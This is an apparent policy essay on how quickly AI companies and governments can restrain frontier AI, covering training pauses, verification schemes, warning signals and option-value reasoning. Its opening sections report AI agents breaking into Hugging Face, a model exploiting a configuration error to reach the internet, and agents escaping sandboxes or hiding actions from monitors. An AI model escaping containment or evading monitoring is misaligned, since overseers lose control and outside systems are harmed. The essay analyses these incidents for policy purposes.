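An AI company can stop its own work without waiting for a law. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors what models do during training and alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic's equivalent blocks a suspicious action before the model can carry it out, according to CNA. Making it safe to resume work takes much longer than pausing it.

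After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many tasks involving its Astra model were waiting to move to more secure systems. It restarted that run on 28 August.

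About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This time it had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them get out and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

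The lead time for OpenAI's response to the July attack was therefore at least ten weeks, not two, because the company was still finding ways out of its research systems in September. Outsiders haven't confirmed that the response is complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

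Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them by 31 August. It also stopped its riskiest reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by early September, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026), but some was still waiting for a manual review or a better detector.

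Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This rule is better than a fixed number of weeks because it ties the end of the response to the result. But a company that writes and judges its own criteria can relax them.

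In November, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Unlike the summer pauses, this one did not follow a particular incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then.

### What a pause buys

A pause gives a company time to build safeguards, but the company has to use that time. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for "wise use of the time we gain". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls. He also wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable, so they wouldn't depend on each company's decision at the time.

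There is some evidence that OpenAI used its time to do more safety work. OpenAI reports that the working weeks it recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that the growth sped up after its response to the July attack. That increase would cut a ten-week job to under six weeks if safety work could be divided neatly among people, but it rarely can. Hours worked also don't show whether the safeguards got better.

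Rivals matter too. If a dangerous capability arrives when the first company reaches it, one company's pause delays that date by at most:

time gained = the shorter of the pause and the company's lead over its nearest active rival

If a company leads by four weeks and pauses for six, it delays the frontier by four weeks at most, and a pause by a company in second place doesn't delay it at all. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, even a pause by every American company would delay the frontier by less than a year unless China joined in.

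There was no general stop in 2026. OpenAI released two GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, the month Anthropic had been due to start pretraining, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI must have been preparing them for some time, so the releases aren't evidence that it took advantage of Anthropic's delay.

The formula applies only to harms that any leading developer could cause. If the danger is that one company's agents will escape from its systems, a pause by that company helps regardless of what its rivals do. The summer pauses mostly addressed that kind of danger, so they did not fail just because competitors kept working.

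Amodei has also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extreme capabilities, which makes the waits total 84 days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit. It may be useful as a trial, but 84 days is little time for a government that needs years to respond.

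Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. That objection would be weaker if each country could check that the others had stopped too.

### How soon countries could check one another

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for checking that countries follow rules on large-scale AI. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. The layers apply to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so small projects would escape them.

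| Layer | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Safe channels, protection and rewards for staff | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Access to the people who do the work | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies already do this |
| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Devices that both sides trust; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips |
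| Sensors that measure, for example, power use | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and small trusted clusters | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips |
| Security features inside chips | New designs, and possibly the replacement of insecure chips | Some versions are common; strong ones need new chips |

The three that rely on people need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose each person in a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, a project with 200 staff has an 87% chance of exposure within the year, but a project with 20 staff has only an 18% chance. If AI replaces most of the staff, fewer people will be able to report anything.

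The sensor method works more like an audit. A country declares the work its chips have done, and inspectors repeat part of it on computers that both sides trust to check the results. They then compare the total declared work with the amount implied by the data centre's power use. If the power use implies more work than the country declared, the chips have also done undeclared work.

In this comparison, a measurement error of 10% could let a country hide a banned training run every month. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. The error would then be about 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run.

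Baker and colleagues think research and infrastructure limit how soon the technical layers can be ready. Engineers have to design and manufacture the devices, build the trusted clusters, and find ways to detect code written to fool the inspectors. Until there is substantial progress on this work, countries could probably get around the technical layers. Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but they list the main open problems without dates, so any estimate of the total time is a guess.

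For features built into chips, production adds another delay. Suppose manufacturers adopt a secure design and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If nobody discards the old chips, they still make up half the stock after one year and an eighth after three. That might be enough to monitor most frontier training, but it wouldn't account for old chips in secret sites, whose absolute number doesn't fall.

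Barnett (2026) adds that rival states might reject a monitoring method merely because they suspect somebody can defeat it. A state's tests therefore have to convince the other side's experts as well as its own. His last resort, switching the chips off, would need much less research.

Barnett also argues that countries need largely the same monitoring whether they want to stop AI development, slow it or require certain safety techniques. So engineers can begin work on it before governments agree on which they want.

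### What can happen at the same time

The lead time for a treaty is the length of the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another, not the sum of all the steps, because some can happen at the same time. Diplomats can negotiate while engineers develop sensors, for example. But countries are unlikely to move their chips into monitored data centres before there is an agreement, and nobody can install the sensors until they work and the chips are in place.

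The durations below are invented to show how this works.

| Step | Has to wait for | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate an agreement | Nothing | 18 months | 3 months |
| Develop and test monitoring devices | Nothing | 24 months | Already done |
| Find the chips and move them to monitored sites | The agreement | 12 months | 6 months |
| Install the devices | The devices and the moved chips | 6 months | 3 months |
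| Total | | 36 months | 12 months |

Without preparation, the four steps would take 60 months if governments did them one after another. Running steps in parallel would cut this to 36 months: 30 for the agreement and the movement of chips together, and another six for installation. Device development has six months to spare, so finishing it early wouldn't bring the treaty into effect any sooner.

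Preparation shortens the response because some of the work is done before a country decides whether to restrain AI, and it doesn't commit the country to doing so. Engineers finish the devices, officials keep a register of chips so that they know where to look, and diplomats agree on most of the text.

A frightening event can speed up a response, but it may not shorten it to weeks. Baker and colleagues point out that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Cuban Missile Crisis led to deep and relatively quick cooperation, even between rivals. The UN Security Council imposed binding counter-terrorism duties on every country 17 days after the 2001 attacks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the partial test ban about ten months after the missile crisis, but they left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The ban relied on methods that each side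 already had for detecting the others' tests.

Fear speeds up diplomacy more than engineering. Suppose a crisis cuts the negotiation in the table from 18 months to one. The chips are then in place after 13 months, but the devices still take 24, so the treaty takes effect after 30 months instead of 36. If the devices were ready beforehand, the same crisis would cut the whole response to 19 months.

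Recent experience with AI gives little reason to expect lawmakers to move quickly in an emergency. The EU delayed its high-risk AI rules by a year or more during a summer of serious incidents. Even the Montreal Protocol took just over eight years from signature to end most CFC production in rich countries.

### Combining the lead time with the time left

Nobody knows the commitment date, so a lead time gives only a probability of success. Suppose the harm is equally likely to become unavoidable at any time from the start of 2028 to the start of 2036. A response succeeds if it starts working before then:

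probability of success = (2036 − start date − lead time) / 8

The result can't go below 0 or above 1. A three-year response that starts at the beginning of 2027 takes effect at the beginning of 2030. Six of the eight years in the range remain at that point, so it has a 75% chance of arriving in time. If it starts at the beginning of 2029, the chance is 50%.

| Lead time | Start in 2027 | Start in 2029 | Start in 2031 |
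|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 years | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Each year of delay subtracts 12.5 percentage points, whether it comes before or after governments decide. Cutting the lead time from three years to one therefore adds 25 points if the response starts in 2029.

A government that spends 2027 and 2028 preparing, then starts a one-year response in 2029, has the same 75% chance as one that starts the full three-year response in 2027. It also has two more years of evidence before it has to decide. This depends on the preparation finishing on time and shortening the response as planned. If preparation shortens the response only to two years, the chance falls to 62.5%.

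At the start of 2029, there is a one-in-eight chance that the commitment date has passed, in which case preparation cannot help. If it were known that the date had not passed, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 57% for an unprepared government and from 75% to 86% for a prepared one. A government may have to decide without knowing whether it has.

In the same example, assuming that a law works as soon as it passes makes a timely response look much more likely. Suppose a government starts work on a law in 2027 and moves at the EU's pace. If the response worked on the day the law entered into force, three years and four months after the proposal, it would have a 71% chance of being in time. The chance falls to 46% if the response works only when the first enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin, five years and four months after the proposal, and to 21% if it works only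 when the last deferred duties take effect.

A pause moves the commitment date later. If every developer in the world stopped for six weeks, the whole range of dates would move six weeks later, which would add about 1.4 percentage points. Spending those weeks on monitoring devices would add about another 1.4 points if it shortened the response by six weeks.

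## When warnings arrive, and whether they lead to action

A response that takes one year to carry out still fails if governments take ten years to decide on it. The recognition date is harder to estimate than the lead time because it depends on both evidence and governments' willingness to act, which can come decades apart. Britain first regulated asbestos 33 years after a credible report on its dangers.

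The recognition date also differs between actors. Managers who become worried about a model can pause its training the same day. A US federal law needs majorities in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature, and a treaty needs at least two governments. If a response needs all of these actors, its recognition date is the day the last of them agrees.

### Kingdon's policy windows

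The best-known account of when governments act comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he interviewed people in and around the US federal government in the late 1970s to find out why officials took up some ideas about health and transport and ignored others. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. People start to see a situation as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. Elections and changes in the public mood bring in politicians with different priorities. A policy window opens when officials recognise a problem, have a workable proposal and want to act, all at the same time.

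These windows are usually short, because attention moves elsewhere or officials do something small and feel they have dealt with the matter. The people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs therefore prepare proposals in advance and attach them to whatever problem comes along. Some windows open on a schedule, such as at the start of a new Congress, so people can plan for them.

Critics complain that Kingdon's theory explains better than it predicts. After a law passes, a researcher can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a willing politician, and if it fails, the researcher can nearly always say that one of them was missing. Kingdon didn't specify how serious a problem or how ready a proposal has to be. In 2015 Nicole Herweg, Christian Huß and Reimut Zohlnhöfer tried to make the theory testable. One of their hypotheses was that a problem is more likely to open a window the more it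 threatens politicians' chances of re-election. A forecaster can look for that threat in polls, but still can't tell from it when a window will open.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities can improve in months, while good studies of their effects take years. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared for the harm or unable to prevent it.

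This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but it also applies to a sudden jump in capability, which could cause harm before anyone depends on the new model.

One way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance which evidence will trigger which measure, so that officials don't have to start the argument from scratch when the evidence arrives. Another is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, so a lack of evidence delays the developer instead of the regulator. Both approaches still require a political argument, which has to be settled before the danger is clear.

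### Choosing the signals in advance

Agreeing on triggers requires somebody to decide what to watch for. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a method for finding good early signals, which they call "canaries" after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous air.

Suppose a government is worried that people will use AI to manipulate voters. Researchers would first interview those who run online political campaigns about what limits them now. If campaigners say that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot, experts on language would list the advances needed to make bots more convincing. They would then draw an arrow from each advance to any others it makes possible. A canary is an advance with many arrows leading out of it, or one that every route to the harm must pass through. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that software's ability to detect emotion in text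 might be a canary.

They also tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. They drew a map from interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked, and picked three canaries: the ability to break what a model perceives into separate concepts that it can recombine, flexible memory, and reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as intentions. They drew the map's arrows themselves and offered the result only as an illustration.

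Since that map was drawn up in 2021, frontier models have learned to write software and break into computer networks, but nobody can name the month in which they acquired flexible memory. A canary is useful to a government only if people have agreed beforehand on a test and a pass mark. AISI's simulated network attacks come closer to this, because a model either completes a given step or doesn't.

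The signals need testing too. Cremer and Whittlestone would record what a map predicts and compare it with what happens. They also prefer a low threshold for a canary, because they think missing an important change is worse than watching a few things that turn out not to matter. That makes sense if the alarm only starts an investigation. If 20 signals each have a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, an office would face about two false alarms a year. It could easily investigate both, but a government that halted an industry each time would soon start ignoring the alarms.

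Cremer and Whittlestone admit that their method could speed up AI by showing researchers which problems to work on. The method also assumes some delay between the signal and the harm, and they accept that one advance might make the rest possible very quickly. A canary that appears after the latest start date comes too late to start prevention, though it can still help people limit the damage.

### What followed the Hugging Face incident

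In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, and two members of Congress responded to this warning two days later by introducing a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Bill introduced to let the government shut down AI systems | Proposal |
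| Early September | Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic with a public warning | Statement |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national rules | Statement |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Statement, with one voluntary step |
| 26 September | The US and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Agreement to talk |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Voluntary step |
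| 16 November | The US tightens controls on Chinese use of AI chips | Binding rule |
| 3 December | The accord's signatories accept deadlines | Voluntary step |

Many of the statements came from inside the industry. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had 175 million views, and that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger agreed with him and put the risk above 10%. AI company employees also published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In his essay, Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the news agency ANI reported that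 Altman promised to match this.

Politicians disagreed about how seriously to take the warnings. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, told Ahmed that people had to take such worries seriously, but that getting from today's risks to extinction required some large logical leaps. President Donald Trump called talk of AI risks a hoax and argued that controlling the pace of American research would help China.

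At most three weeks after Coxon's warning, Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits the companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord includes no penalties, has no agency to supervise it and doesn't specify what the auditors have to test. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to tell when a company has broken its promise, though the government still can't fine it.

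Talks between governments moved more slowly. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes the incident channel as one result of a summit that produced no major breakthroughs. When the two leaders met again on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no breakthrough there either. The American treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this.

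### Did the warnings work?

One reading is that visible incidents can lead people to act within weeks. The two leading companies paused some of their work, and the White House had a signed accord ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. That is much faster than the response to almost any historical warning discussed earlier.

Proposals changed quickly too. In June a draft bill in Congress would have stopped states from making their own AI rules for three years. By 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious bills would instead let the federal government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. One would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing, so the lack of a law doesn't mean that companies faced no pressure.

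The other reading is that this attention produced very little binding restraint. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law limiting the training or release of frontier models. State laws applied to some developers, but legislators had mostly begun work on them before July. The accord set no penalty for a company that ignored it, though the company would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

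Each reading is right about a different group. The companies recognised a problem in the summer and acted on the part that threatened their own systems. The public was paying attention, and Congress had some of what Kingdon thought necessary, including plenty of proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September. But Congress lacked agreement and time. On 9 September OpenAI called the policy window open, and a week later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the window for Congress to act before the November elections as "essentially shut".

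The elections then gave Democrats both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This looks like the electoral threat that Herweg and her colleagues had in mind, but the poll asked about AI and data centres together. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills or nearby construction.

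The new seat counts allow a rough estimate of the recognition date for a federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so united Democrats would still need four Republicans. To override a presidential veto with every seat filled and everyone voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, many proposals may fail before the 2028 election cycle because of these thresholds and because Democrats disagree about what they want.

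A binding federal law could therefore come in 2027 if Trump changes his mind or lawmakers attach it to a bill he can't easily veto. Otherwise, supporters may have to wait for a new president in January 2029. In the example from the previous section, a three-year response that starts then has an even chance of finishing in time.

Chip controls show how much faster a government can act when it already has the legal power. On 29 October the New York Times reported on suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Eighteen days later the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, as Lau and colleagues report. The rule was the strongest new federal restriction on AI in the period, and it followed a spying scandal rather than a model's break-in at another company. The timing doesn't prove that the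 scandal caused the rule, but lawmakers also used the scandal to promote chip bills they had drafted earlier, as Kingdon would expect.

### Who gains from urgency?

OpenAI says rules are urgent, and it would help shape them. A fixed cost hurts small companies more than large ones. If audits cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 20% at one earning $100 million. A large company might also persuade the government to make that company's safety practices the standard, which its rivals would then have to copy.

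Lehane anticipates this complaint. He wants the strictest rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, and argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power because frontier companies now largely set their own rules. The exemption protects small developers, at least until they approach the frontier and have to pay to comply, but it doesn't stop the largest companies from influencing what the rules require.

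We can better judge a company's motives by whether it supports rules that would burden it. Lehane wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models break through, a rule that would have applied to OpenAI in July. He also backs some California bills that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse, but he doesn't mention legal liability. A draft bill described by National Law Review would make developers liable when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. Supporting that liability would be more convincing than supporting audits, because OpenAI can't predict how much it would have to pay.

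Some of those who warn have less to gain. NDTV reported that Coxon left Anthropic before his equity vested, which suggests he gave up money. People who say there is no hurry also have interests at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Trump sees AI as an engine for the stock market.

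A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not OpenAI benefits from the rules it now proposes. OpenAI's interests matter more when it proposes a remedy than when it describes the danger, because lawmakers could respond to the same incident with several different laws.

### Waiting for a warning shot

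Many people expect that a limited disaster caused by AI, often called a warning shot, will frighten governments into preventing a larger one. This can work only if the disaster comes early enough, people understand what caused it, and somebody has a suitable proposal ready.

A warning could come too late because the models able to cause a frightening accident may not be much weaker than those able to cause an irreversible one. OpenAI could at least pause the models behind the July break-in, but if the warning came from an open-weight model, no one could recall the model. And if people lose power gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, there may never be a single event that serves as a warning.

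Attribution worked fairly well in July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents within days. A developer with something to hide might be less helpful, and the same event between rival states could be dangerous. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The new incident channel might help, but an investor quoted in the same article asks whether the agreement even defines an "incident".

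People can also agree on who caused an event but disagree about what it means. Someone who already fears a loss of control will see the July break-in as agents ignoring their limits, while others may see an ordinary security failure by a company that had told its models to hack. The evidence supports part of each view, and the two views lead to different laws.

The proposal lawmakers have ready may not fit the incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems offered to third parties. The July break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered the event that prompted it. The bill also applies only if the operator earned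 at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, that would exempt a new model during the months when people know least about it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another member of Congress tried to add rules on containing models to a different bill.

Even a timely, well-understood warning can push a government the wrong way. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States responded by spending much more on science and joining a space race. An AI disaster that people blamed on China, or that made them fear falling behind, could similarly speed up AI development.

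A simple model shows what relying on warnings might cost. Suppose serious incidents happen at random from the start of 2027, at an average of r a year, and each has a chance q of leading a government to act. The chance that it has decided to act within t years is:

1 − e^(−r × q × t)

Here e is about 2.718. With two incidents a year and a one-in-five chance that each leads to action, the average wait is two and a half years. If the commitment date is again equally likely to fall at any time from 2028 to 2036, these are the chances that the response works in time:

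| What the government does | Three-year response | One-year response |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in 2027 without waiting | 75% | 100% |
| Waits; two in five incidents lead to action | 60% | 84% |
| Waits; one in five incidents leads to action | 47% | 70% |

The numbers are invented, and they probably make waiting look better than it is. The calculation is based on incidents being equally likely in 2027 and 2035, but incidents that frighten governments may happen only with more capable AI, and so come later. If no such incident happens before 2030, the chances in the bottom row fall to 16% and 35%.

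## Choosing between acting now, preparing and waiting

A government that waits for a warning is less likely to prevent the harm, but it avoids paying to prevent something that might never have happened. Economists have a method for weighing this trade-off, which they developed for decisions about wilderness.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) study irreversible decisions, such as clearing a forest for farmland. A simple cost-benefit analysis compares the average value of the forest with that of the farm, but leaves out the option of keeping the forest for now and deciding once people know more about its value. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called quasi-option value.

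The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a two-period example in which the farm is worth 100 in each period. The forest is worth 60 in the first period and either 240 (if it turns out to contain valuable species) or 20 in the second, with equal probability.

| Decision today | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
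| Clear the forest | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Preserve it for ever | 60 | 130 | 190 |
| Wait, then choose | 60 | 170 | 230 |

An owner who considered only the first two rows would clear the forest. Waiting is worth 30 more, because the owner can then keep the forest if it turns out to be worth 240 and clear it if it turns out to be worth 20. That 30 is the quasi-option value, as the OECD defines it.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for what the information is worth to an owner who has already decided to keep the forest for the first period:

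value of information = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the second-period values of the forest and the farm, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Here the result is 170 − 130 = 40. It can't be negative, because an owner can ignore useless information. The quasi-option value is 10 lower because preserving the forest for ever is worth 10 less than clearing it today.

The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if people learn nothing in the meantime. Even when they would learn something, the value of waiting for that information, called quasi-option value, can matter less than more basic questions. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but made much less difference than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

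According to the research note *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did with the land. But with AI, nobody can be sure what a future model will be able to do until someone trains it, and training may be the irreversible step. So a government can "wait" in two opposite ways. It can postpone a law while companies go on training models, or it can postpone the training while researchers study existing models, which is more like keeping the forest.

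### When is waiting cheaper?

Suppose that acting now costs 10 and certainly prevents a harm that would cost 100. There is a 20% chance that the danger is real. If the government waits, it will learn the truth, but it will still have time to act only with probability q. The expected cost of waiting is:

0.2 × (10q + 100(1 − q)) = 0.2 × (100 − 90q)

Acting now costs 10 whatever happens, so waiting has a lower expected cost only if q is above about 0.56. If q is 0.4, the expected cost of waiting is 12.8, and the government should act now. But if it can spend 2 on preparation that raises q to 0.9, the expected cost of waiting falls to 3.8. The total is then 5.8 including the preparation, which is less than the cost of acting now or of waiting without preparing.

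Each 10-percentage-point increase in q saves 1.8, so preparation here would be cheaper than acting now if it cost less than 6.2, but this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Waiting is cheaper if q is above |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| The danger is real with probability 10% | 0% |
| The danger is real with probability 50% | 89% |
| The harm costs 1,000 | 96% |
| Acting costs 20 | 0% |
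| The response works only 70% of the time, early or late | 33% |

The fourth row matters most to people who fear human extinction. If the harm causes a loss of 1,000, the prepared government's expected loss is 23.8, more than twice that of acting now, because even a 10% chance of being too late adds a lot to the expected loss when the harm is this large. People who agree about how fast governments can respond may therefore disagree about whether to prepare or act now solely because they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

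It is also easy to overestimate q. If preparation gives a 90% chance of having enough time, and politicians have a 60% chance of acting on the evidence, q is only 0.54. Waiting then has an expected loss of 12.3, including the preparation, so acting now is again the better choice. Monitoring devices and draft treaties are worth much less if the government will ignore the warning.

### When the policy is hard to undo

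Only one choice in the forest example is irreversible, but *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers a climate problem in which both choices are. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, in case the damage proves permanent. It may also want to spend less on pollution-control equipment, in case that spending proves wasteful. These motives conflict, so irreversibility alone doesn't show that a government should act early.

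Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the prospect of better information doesn't always justify cutting emissions more now, contrary to what some economists had thought. Even the simplest model of global warming met neither of the known conditions that would guarantee a general answer. They then adapted a model based on real data and found that, for most of the values they tried, the prospect of learning justified cutting emissions less now. The reason may be that a government that can cut harder after bad news has less need to cut beforehand as a precaution, but this reasoning fails if the bad news comes after the commitment date.

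*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it can fail when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. Saphores and Carr studied a pollutant that builds up. They found no simple rule when uncertainty was small, but when it was large enough, society should cut emissions immediately. Uncertainty about AI is large, but this result would apply only if the harm from AI accumulated in a similar way, and the harm from a single dangerous release does not.

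AI policies can also be hard to undo. A government can lift a pause on AI development in a day, but by then its researchers may have moved abroad, and a rival that kept developing AI may stay ahead. An agency set up to inspect data centres may find new justifications for continuing after its original purpose has gone.

Suppose the early restriction in the example costs 10 if the danger is real but 30 if it isn't, because legislators take years to repeal it. Acting now then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26, compared with 20 for doing nothing. If legislators instead write a rule in stages, which costs 4 at first and another 6 only if the danger is confirmed, the expected cost is 5.2, slightly less than the 5.8 for preparing and waiting. A restriction that expires unless lawmakers renew it can therefore be better than delay, provided that the first stage prevents the harm while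 everyone is learning whether the danger is real.

### Restrain AI early, or build the means to do so?

Barnett thinks governments should act before they have clear evidence, because they may not see the point of no return coming. They can reverse restraints they imposed too early, but not the results of acting too late. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* supports this by explaining why testing a finished model may not be enough. Dangerous abilities may appear only after people connect the model to other software, a capable model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and thieves can steal a model its developer decided not to release. The article therefore calls for developers to give safety guarantees before they train a model.

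The best reply is that this argument could be made at almost any time. Nobody knew exactly where the threshold was in 2019 either, and a government that had stopped AI development then would have lost a great deal for little gain in safety. Not knowing where the danger begins is a reason for caution only if the danger is probably near. The case for restraint is stronger in 2026 because companies now report that AI is speeding up their own research, not because the threshold is uncertain.

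Barnett's recommendations are more modest than his reasoning might suggest. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring equipment, require companies to report capabilities and incidents, and start exchanging information with China. He says none of this amounts to a halt. These measures are preparations for restraint, and people who reject a halt could support most of them.

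In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments spend public money on the ability to regulate AI without yet doing much regulating. They expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its risks, and they think heavy rules written now would probably be bad or drive development elsewhere. But they also think competing companies will neglect risks that fall on everyone else, and that governments take years to learn how to regulate. Their measures include secure ways for governments to collect information from AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute, government testing of models, and voluntary standards for protecting model weights.

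This approach fits the original example well because it raises q without all the downsides of acting. The Commerce Department could introduce the new American chip controls quickly in November because it already had the legal power it needed, which also supports this approach.

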